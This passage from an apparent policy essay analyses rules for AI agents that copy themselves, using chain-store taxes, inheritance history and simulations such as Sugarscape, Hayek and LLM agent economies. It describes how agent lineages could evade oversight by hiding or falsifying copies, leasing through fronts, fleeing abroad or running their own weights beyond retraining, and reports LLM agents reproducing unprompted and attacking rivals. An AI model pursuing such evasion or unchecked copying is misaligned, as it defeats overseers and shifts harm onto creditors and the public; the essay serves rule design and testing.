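US states have tried something close to the rising fee. Harper counts 28 states that passed taxes on chain stores, many of which charged more per store as the chain grew. In *Fox v. Standard Oil* (1935), as summarised by the legal website Justia, the Supreme Court held that a state could make such a tax heavy enough to discourage chains from adding stores, reasoning that a chain's power grows with the number of its stores. Pennsylvania's tax, described in Time's *Chainsters' Tussle*, rose from $1 for a single store to $500 for each store in a chain of more than 500.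 The grocery chain A&P had 2,100 stores there, so it owed $1,050,000 a year.

Iowa's 1935 law added a tax on sales, which reached 10 percent on anything above $9 million. A&P sold $8.5 million a year in Iowa at a profit of 1.75 percent. It already faced a 9 percent rate on its last $500,000 of sales, so any further growth would have lost money. A tax whose rate rises with sales can therefore limit the size of a business with thin margins, as many lineages of agents would have.

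By 1940, court rulings had left only fairly modest versions of these taxes in force, and Harper concludes that they had very little effect on the size of chains. Inflation then made the fees trivial. A copy fee set in dollars could become trivial much sooner if lineages doubled their wealth in months.

### Ways around the rules and how to spot them

Campaigners against chain stores complained that small local grocery chains paid most of a tax on each store, while Sears paid little because its stores were large. Under a tax on each copy, an agent can likewise put its money into one larger agent instead of more copies. Arbel and colleagues note that extra computing power lets an agent reason for longer and remember more. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a digital mind's speed would at first take about twice the hardware, so one fast agent could replace several slow ones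 at a similar price. If this happened, computing power per registered agent would rise while the number of agents stayed the same. A tax on computing power would cover both larger agents and additional copies.

An agent could also pay a company to make copies on its behalf. Standard Oil of Indiana announced it would stop running its filling stations in Iowa, and oil companies increasingly leased stations to nominally independent operators. The companies kept control through short leases and the supply of petrol. Many oilmen conceded that Iowa's tax had done their business good, according to Time's *Iowa Way*. Harper doubts that the tax was the main cause of the shift to leasing, because the shift had begun earlier and spread to states without such taxes. Leasing also let the companies avoid social security taxes and disputes with unions.

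A hosting firm could lease copies to an agent in the same way. Likely signs of this are short contracts and a firm whose copies all work for one lineage. Colorado tried to address the problem by looking at control instead of ownership. Time reported that the state billed seven carmakers $531,120, arguing that they operated a chain because they supervised their dealers.

Other copies might run under false names or without registration. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents might erase or falsify their records without reliable record-keeping systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each copy should register when it starts, under rules written in advance, because agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to decide each case. The person responsible for an agent could be liable for its unregistered copies, and registered agents could be required to report any unregistered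 ones they met. A lineage that hid copies would probably buy more computing power and finish more jobs than its registered copies could account for.

A lineage can sometimes avoid a quota legally by using temporary programs without accounts instead of copies that count as economic participants. In the route-planning simulation by Gurney and Morstatter, the version that treated copies as new suppliers ended with 40 participants. The version that used temporary programs ended with 24, after another 64 programs had started and finished. Both did identical work, but a quota of 30 participants would have allowed only the second. A quota on running programs would be harder to avoid in this way.

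### Countries with different rules

An agent can try to avoid one country's rules by renting a server in another. *Human Indignity* describes a company run by an algorithm that copies itself abroad and then dissolves the original, which may put the copy beyond the first country's reach. If there are copies in three countries, a court that seizes one copy's assets does not affect the others.

Strict countries could also lose business. Suppose the lineages in two countries start with equal total wealth. One country requires the bond, so its lineages' wealth grows 6 percent per period, while wealth in the other grows 15 percent. After 20 periods, the lineages in the lenient country hold 84 percent of the combined wealth. Its server owners and tax office would gain, while some of the unpaid debts and accidents would fall on people elsewhere. Each government would therefore be tempted to require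 a slightly smaller bond than its neighbours.

A country can remove part of this advantage by applying its rules to any copy that sells there. It could also count a lineage's copies abroad when it sets the fee for those at home. Louisiana taxed chain stores this way. The rates, listed in vLex's *Great Atlantic Pacific Tea Co v. Grosjean*, ranged from $10 a store for chains of up to ten stores to $550 a store for chains of more than 500, counting stores in every state. A&P had only 106 stores in Louisiana but fell in the top class. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1937, according to Justia's summary of the decision. To count copies the same way, a government would need other countries' records.

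Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise each other's A-corps if they met minimum standards, much as the Basel Accords set common rules for banks. One standard could be a minimum bond. Even then, some copying would probably stay hidden. Hanson thought uploads might use cryptography to copy themselves secretly even under a world government. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to inspect private computers, and suggest an AI inspector that reports any crime and forgets everything else it saw. Many people would find this very intrusive as a way to enforce a copying fee, although Bostrom and Shulman mainly want inspections to protect digital minds from abuse.

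### The objection from reproductive liberty

Shulman and Bostrom accept that limits like these would violate reproductive liberty if a government imposed them on humans today. But they argue that humans who could have a baby every few minutes would soon accept such limits too, so applying them to digital minds need not be unfair. Bostrom and Shulman compare these limits to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations because they have so much more power to use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that many human rights make no sense for digital people, and warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over.

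The comparison with babies supports a bond that covers what a copy needs, but not necessarily a larger one meant to slow the lineage's growth. The larger bond would need a separate justification, such as the danger of one lineage becoming too powerful. Requiring a bond also makes having offspring depend on wealth. In the example, a lineage with 50 can't make any copies, while one with 50,000 can make as many as it has work for. The state could lend poor lineages the bond for their first copy, but each lineage should get only one such loan, because otherwise every new copy would ask for its own.

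Some copying also produces no offspring. An agent that moves to another server starts a new instance there and shuts down the old one. Bostrom and Shulman think a digital mind can survive such a move. A fair rule would therefore charge for an increase in the number of running copies but not for moves, and would check that the old instance had stopped.

### The objection from lost output

Every effective condition also prevents some useful work. In the bond table, the bond cuts the earnings of the lineage with 1,000 from 150 a period to 60. In the crowded market, a cap of 250 copies would halve the work customers get and raise its price from 13 a day to about 14.90. The owners of computers would also collect less, about 10.40 a day from each copy instead of 11, and from half as many copies.

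Hanson proposed taxing copies rather than forbidding them, and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out, such as workers whose wages had fallen. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than with free copying but still faster than without any uploads. The government would have to avoid paying out the money per copy, since each new copy would then have a claim to a share.

Hanson also argued that, counted per copy, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich, because each copy in a large lineage may own very little. Hanson warned against especially heavy taxes on uploads too, because segregated groups revolt more often than groups with close ties to the rest of society, which rarely do. A fee that rises with lineage size would spare small lineages, but the poorest copies may belong to the largest ones.

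## Testing the rules on simulated economies and human inheritance

A fee or liability rule that looks sound may have a gap that nobody notices until agents start using it. A drafter can look for such gaps beforehand by running a simulated economy, changing one rule, then running it again from the start and comparing the results. Simulated agents that follow a few fixed instructions cost almost nothing to run, but they can't think of a way around a rule. Language-model agents might, but every decision they make costs money. Records of human families are also a useful check because families have held actual property for many generations, provided the drafter allows for the ways copying differs from having children.

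### Inheritance in Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented the best-known simulation of this kind, Sugarscape, in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Sugar grows on a grid, and each agent moves to the richest site it can see and collects the sugar there. The sugar it has saved is its wealth. Agents differ in how far they see and how much sugar they burn per turn. An agent dies when it runs out of sugar or reaches its maximum age.

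Two neighbours of opposite sex can have a child if both are of fertile age, an empty site is beside them, and each has at least as much sugar as it started with. The parents supply the child's starting sugar, and the child gets each trait from one parent or the other. An optional inheritance rule divides a dead agent's sugar equally among its living children. Under the credit rule, a fertile agent that has too little sugar to have a child may borrow from a neighbour with sugar to spare, if its income looks high enough to repay the loan.

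Inheritance weakened selection in Epstein and Axtell's simulation. Tyson (1997) reports in *Artificial Societies* that agents' average eyesight got worse over time when they could inherit sugar. Epstein explained that "inheriting sugar buffers you against natural selection", because a short-sighted agent with rich parents can live on its inheritance. A lineage of AI agents could similarly use accumulated wealth to support copies that don't earn enough to cover their costs. A test that starts every lineage with little money would miss this effect.

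Sugarscape's debt rules also have a gap. *The Specification of Sugarscape* (Kehoe, 2015) restates the rules in a formal mathematical language. In that version, a dead agent's children inherit its sugar and any loans owed to it, but its own debts disappear. Creditors lose their money in the same way when an AI agent gives its funds to a copy and shuts itself down before they can sue. The gap does little harm in Sugarscape because agents there can't choose when to die.

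Writing the rules out formally exposed ambiguities too. In Kehoe's prose, each parent gives the child half of its sugar, but in the formulas, each gives half of the sugar it started with. If both parents started with 20 and now have 200, the child gets 200 according to the prose and 20 according to the formulas. Anyone comparing inheritance rules could therefore get opposite results from two programs that are both meant to implement Sugarscape.

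*Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies* (Stevenson, 2021) later studied a simpler foraging society and found that reproduction costs reduced inequality by more than their effect on population growth would explain. Selection also pushed the growth rate to its maximum, which led to a tragedy of the commons, in which foragers harm one another by overusing a shared resource. The results only weakly support charging AI agents for copies, because the foragers take free food, while AI agents would have to buy computing power from its owners.

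### Programs that own money

Eric Baum's Hayek system (1999) is an economy of small programs that solve puzzles together, such as stacking coloured blocks to match a pattern. Each round, the programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, makes its moves, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. A program therefore profits only if it leaves the puzzle in a state worth more than it paid.

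Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a version with rules much like separate accounts. A program with more than ten times the standard endowment creates a slightly altered copy and pays the copy's endowment itself. It then takes a tenth of the copy's profit. If the copy's wealth falls below its endowment, the system deletes the copy and returns its remaining money to its creator. Varying the creator's share of profit from zero to a quarter made little difference.

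Hayek's best run started from random code and learned to solve almost 90 percent of puzzles with 200 blocks in the goal stack, while competing methods managed at most eight blocks. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Baum's main change from earlier learning markets was to strictly enforce property rights, which made Hayek resemble a familiar market.

Baum and Durdanovic also tried breaking their own rules. Normally, a program that controls the puzzle can keep control by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. When they instead picked the winner at random, with higher bids only improving a program's chances, the system never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks. When they left a way to create money, programs learned to exploit it and stopped solving hard puzzles. When they set the tax on computing too high, the economy was left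 with programs little better than random.

They blame a similar problem for the failure of an older system by John Holland, in which all programs active when a reward arrived usually shared it. A program could make money just by being active at the right moment, even if it made the result worse. A per-head claim has the same flaw, because a copy can collect without contributing.

Hayek is little help in drafting liability rules, because its programs can never bid more than they own, so they have no debts, and there are no outsiders for them to harm. Baum and Durdanovic also measured how well the whole economy solved puzzles, not how its wealth was divided among lineages.

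### Copying without property

Tierra, an artificial world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, has no money. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray started with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The memory had room for about 60,000 instructions, or 750 such programs. According to *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, Tierra's operating system gives processor time to the growing population and kills some programs when the memory is full.

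Tierra gives every program running time, so no copy has to earn it. The programs that copied themselves fastest became more common. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Some programs became parasites that used other programs' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Others evolved immunity, and a third group captured the parasites and made them copy their captors. Later, groups evolved that could reproduce only by cooperating, and programs that cheated invaded them.

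Tierra shows how quickly copying can become the only thing that determines a program's success when nothing else brings it resources. But Tierra differs from Hayek in nearly every respect besides property rights, so it isn't a controlled test of them. For example, Tierra has no useful work for programs to do, so no program could have succeeded by being productive.

### Language models in simulated economies

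*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Hayek that uses language-model agents. The agents all run on the same model but have different instructions, and some have only one tool. As in Hayek, agents bid for turns and pay the previous winner. They also pay rent between tasks, and the system deletes any agent with a negative balance. It makes altered copies of rich agents and replaces bankrupt ones with corrected versions.

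*Economy of Minds* tested which parts of its system mattered by removing them one at a time. On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5 percent correct, according to the project page. The average fell to 33.5 percent without copies of rich agents and to 26 percent without corrected versions of bankrupt ones, so learning from failures mattered more than copying success. Another test added a generalist agent with every tool. Its lineage grew briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each.

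On mathematics problems, a population of restricted agents averaged 43.9 percent, below the 51.9 percent scored by the same model working alone without restrictions. The headline result of 57 percent was the population's best run. Someone drafting a law could similarly overestimate its effects if they saw only the best run of a simulation.

The system also can't test a law about paying for copies, because it makes copying too easy. Each new agent gets starting money that doesn't come from a parent, and a bankrupt agent's lineage gets another chance for free. When rent pushes an agent's balance below zero, the system removes the agent and cancels its small debt. No agent pursues copies for their own sake, so the experiment contains nothing like a copy-maximizing lineage.

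In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape to see whether they would choose to reproduce. Moving used 2 units of an agent's energy, standing still used 1, and having offspring used 150. The researchers described the world and the available actions to the agents but didn't instruct them to survive or reproduce.

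The agents reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, though a sizeable minority saved much more first. Masumori and Ikegami ran this experiment only with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, because unrestricted growth made the bills too high. They capped the population at 60 for longer runs with other models.

This is weak evidence that language models are inclined to reproduce. "Reproduce" was on a short list of actions, and agents had little else to do with spare energy. Behavior also depended heavily on wording. When two starving agents were side by side with no food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages are consistent with just six trials per condition, which would mean five attacks versus one.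 Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy. Anyone testing a property rule this way would need several wordings, many more trials, and the models that the rule will govern.

The file-sharing servers of Dogariu and Pouwelse are more like AI agents that pay for their own copies, because each parent pays for its child and the child inherits its caution. But their design moves each child's caution a fifth of the way back towards a middle value, so only about a third of an ancestor's difference from that value is left after five generations. Selection has to work against this pull. Without it, lineages of AI agents that copied their goals exactly could drift much further apart.

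The simulations differ in the features that matter most for a law on copying:

| Simulation | Who pays for a new agent | What happens to wealth at death | Can an agent leave unpaid debts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape | Both parents | Living children share it, if inheritance is on | Yes |
| Hayek | The creator | It returns to the creator | No |
| Tierra | Nobody | There is none | No |
| Language models on a grid | The parent | An attacker can take it | No |
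| Economy of Minds | The system | None is left | Yes, small ones |
| File-sharing servers | The parent | The richest server gets what is left | No |

### One heir or equal shares

Human societies have tried both dividing estates equally among children and leaving everything to one heir. Joseph Stiglitz compared the two mathematically in *Distribution of Income and Wealth Among Individuals* (1969). If families have the same wages, saving habits and number of children, equal division tends to even out wealth over time. Leaving everything to one child can keep wealth unequal forever.

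Ignoring marriage, suppose an inheritance grows by half over a person's lifetime, the person adds 50 saved from wages, and everyone has two children. Under equal division, a child of someone who inherited 1,000 gets (1,500 + 50) ÷ 2 = 775, and a child of someone who inherited nothing gets 25. Over the generations, everyone's inheritance approaches 100.

If one child gets everything, the average inheritance also approaches 100, but half of all people inherit nothing. About one person in a thousand comes from ten or more unbroken generations of heirs and inherits at least 5,667. Together these people hold about 11 percent of all wealth.

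Inheritance rules that change inequality between people may not change inequality between families. If one family starts with 1,000 and another with nothing, the first has 61 percent of their combined wealth after ten generations, whichever way parents divide it. The poorer family gains ground because its members save from their wages. If wages left nothing to save, it would never catch up, however equally parents divided their wealth. A law that made agents divide their money equally among copies could therefore reduce inequality between copies without changing which lineages were rich.

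Family size can matter far more than how an inheritance is divided. If people in the poor family had three children each instead of two, their family would hold about 93 percent of the combined wealth after ten generations. But its latest generation would have 59,049 members, compared with 1,024 in the other family. The example assumes that all of them earn enough to save 50. With that many near-identical copies looking for work, pay would almost certainly fall.

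A change in French law gives some idea of how parents respond to inheritance rules. In 1793 the revolutionary government required parents to divide their property equally among all their children, which was already the custom in some regions but not others. In *Revolutionary Transition* (2023), Victor Gay, Paula Gobbi and Marc Goñi compared women young enough to have children after the reform with women who were too old. They estimate that the reform reduced family size by about half a child where it changed the local custom. They argue that parents had fewer children to avoid splitting up farms and other assets, which lose value when divided.

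If inheritance had to be split equally, an agent that needs 50 servers to earn anything would have the same reason to limit its copies as a farmer has to limit the number of children, because each heir could end up with too little to earn a living. That reason would be much weaker if the agent could rent servers by the hour, because its copies wouldn't need to inherit any.

In *Primogeniture, Equal Sharing, and the U.S. Distribution of Wealth* (1980), Paul Menchik found that wealthy parents in Connecticut usually left their children equal shares, although the law let them favor one child. These parents presumably cared about each child, but an agent that cares only about its lineage's total wealth would choose whatever division earned the most.

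### How strongly wealth passes down

In 2009 Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues published *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, a study of 21 populations. They counted land and livestock as wealth, but also strength, skills and social ties, and measured how closely children's wealth followed their parents'.

| Type of society | Strength of transmission | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
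|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Small-scale gardeners | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Farmers with ploughs or permanent fields | 0.36 | 0.48 |

A strength of 0.43 means that if one parent is 10 percent richer than another, the richer parent's children will on average be about 4 percent richer than the other's. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Societies that live off herds and land tend to be more unequal than those that live by hunting, because parents can easily pass on herds and land, while each child has to learn to hunt.

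A copy can start with all of its parent's skills as well as some of its money. Among herders, a tenfold gap in wealth between two families would shrink on average to 1.2-fold after three generations. If the wealth transmission coefficient between parent agents and their copies were 0.95, the gap would still be about sevenfold. Nobody has measured this coefficient for agents. It could be lower than the copying of skills suggests, because a skill that every competitor can copy soon stops earning much.

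### When richer people had more children

For a long time, wealth helped English families multiply. Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton's *Survival of the Richest* (2006) uses wills from 1585 to 1638 to compare men's wealth with the number of children who outlived them. The richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Since the economy was barely growing, there weren't enough good positions for these children, and many ended up poorer than their parents.

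Rich English families thus gained members without necessarily gaining wealth, as an AI lineage does when it makes more copies than it has work for. The evidence is limited because many poor men left no will and wills don't always name every child.

The pattern did not last. Clark and Neil Cummins found in *Malthus to Modernity* (2015) that wealthier English families began having fewer children around 1780, about a century before births fell in the country as a whole. Births also fell in other countries as they grew richer. The world average has dropped from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two, and South Korea's was 0.72 in 2023. Most people in rich countries could afford to feed more children than they have.

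This is strong evidence against the idea that anything able to pay for offspring will keep producing them. Human parents also spend money on comfort, travel and the children they already have. Agents might also prefer to spend their money on other things.

Some of the reasons people have small families don't apply to agents, however. Raising children takes years of parents' time, which costs high earners the most in lost wages, and school and housing are expensive too. A copy needs no upbringing, and an agent may make one purely as an investment.

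### What exact copying changes

The bigger difference is in how tastes pass down. Suppose 1 percent of a population wants many offspring and leaves twice as many successors per member as everyone else. If all the successors share the taste, this group makes up 56 percent of the population after seven generations. If half of them lose it in each generation, the group stays at about 1 percent, because the losses cancel out the extra successors.

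Human children often reject their parents' views on family size, and seven human generations take about two centuries. When most children keep their parents' preference for large families, that preference can spread even in a country with low birth rates. The Amish, who have large families and keep most of their children in the church, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to some 400,000 today. Agents that copied their goals exactly and replaced themselves every 100 days would go through seven generations in less than two years.

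Exact copying would preserve restraint as faithfully as eagerness, so the danger comes from a mixed population, where one developer's mistake or one user's instruction can create the eager minority. Developers could also interrupt the process by retraining the models that agents rent, but not if agents run their own copies of the weights.

All this concerns the number of agents, and agents eager to copy themselves may stay poor if each copy has to live on its own earnings. The fall in human birth rates therefore gives people drafting the rules little reason to worry less about copy-maximizing agents, but good reason not to assume that most agents will maximize copies.

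### A protocol for testing a rule

A useful test would combine features that existing simulations have only separately. Parents would pay for their copies, copies could borrow and cause harm, and agents in some lineages would want copies for their own sake. Two teams should program the rule independently from its legal text. If their results differ, as they might for the sugar that agents start with in Sugarscape, the text needs revision before further testing.

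| Part of the test | What to include |
|---|---|
| Rules | Who owns the property, how copies divide it, who owes the debts, what an agent pays before copying |
| Lineages | Copy-maximizing, profit-seeking, patient, reckless, and one that pays a human household's bills |
| Starting wealth | Equal shares, and one lineage with most of the money |
| Earnings | Copies that return more than other investments, copies that return less, and a boom followed by a slump |
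| Copying of goals | Exact, and with small random changes |
| Enforcement | Full records of descent, and records that agents can falsify |

Four kinds of owner, five ways to divide assets, three liability rules and ten conditions on copying (including no condition) make 600 sets of rules. Running each 60 times takes 36,000 runs. That is easy with simple programs but expensive with language models, so the simple programs should come first, to pick out the few best sets. Language-model agents could then search those for loopholes, with a reward for any lineage that found one. Baum and Durdanovic's programs found every leak of money in their economy without being intelligent, so capable agents should find more.

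Sixty runs are enough to catch common failures but not rare ones. If a copy-maximizing lineage never takes most of the wealth in 60 runs, the true chance could still be as high as 5 percent. It would take about 300 runs without that outcome to rule out a chance above 1 percent.

Each run should record these measures:

- **Headcount share and wealth share.** The test should keep the highest value as well as the last one, because a lineage that is rich for a short time could use its money to change the rules.
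- **Concentration of wealth, counted by lineage.** Suppose one agent has 1,000 and nine others have 100 each. If the rich one splits into ten copies with 100 each, all 19 accounts are equal and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.43 to 0. Its lineage still holds 53 percent of the wealth.
- **Unpaid harms.** These are the damage a lineage does to outsiders minus what the victims manage to collect.
- **Human wealth and total output.** Both can rise or fall independently of any lineage's share.

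Testers shouldn't reject a rule just because the copy-maximizing lineage ends up with a large share of the wealth, since copies may have been the best investment. To check, they should rerun the same world, replacing that lineage with a profit-seeking one. The rule has failed if the copy-maximizing lineage takes most of the wealth even though its last copies earn less than the money would have earned elsewhere, because somebody else must then be paying for its losses.

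A simpler test is to give a lineage an extra copy that does no work. If the lineage ends up richer, the rule rewards copying itself. A fund that pays every copy equally fails this test, and so does a levy with a separate exemption for each account. Testers should repeat the test with hidden copies and with copies in separate companies, because a rule may pass only when everyone registers their copies honestly.

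A rule also fails if it lets a reckless lineage grow richer than careful ones by leaving outsiders to bear the harm it causes, as in the earlier example of separate liability. This is true even if the lineage has few copies and no interest in making more.

The testers also need a run with no rule and another with a complete ban on copying. A ban would pass every test so far, because no lineage could grow by copying, but it would also prevent all the useful work that copies might do. If a proposed rule leaves humans poorer than they would be with no rule, or the economy produces little more than it would under the ban, that should also count against the rule.
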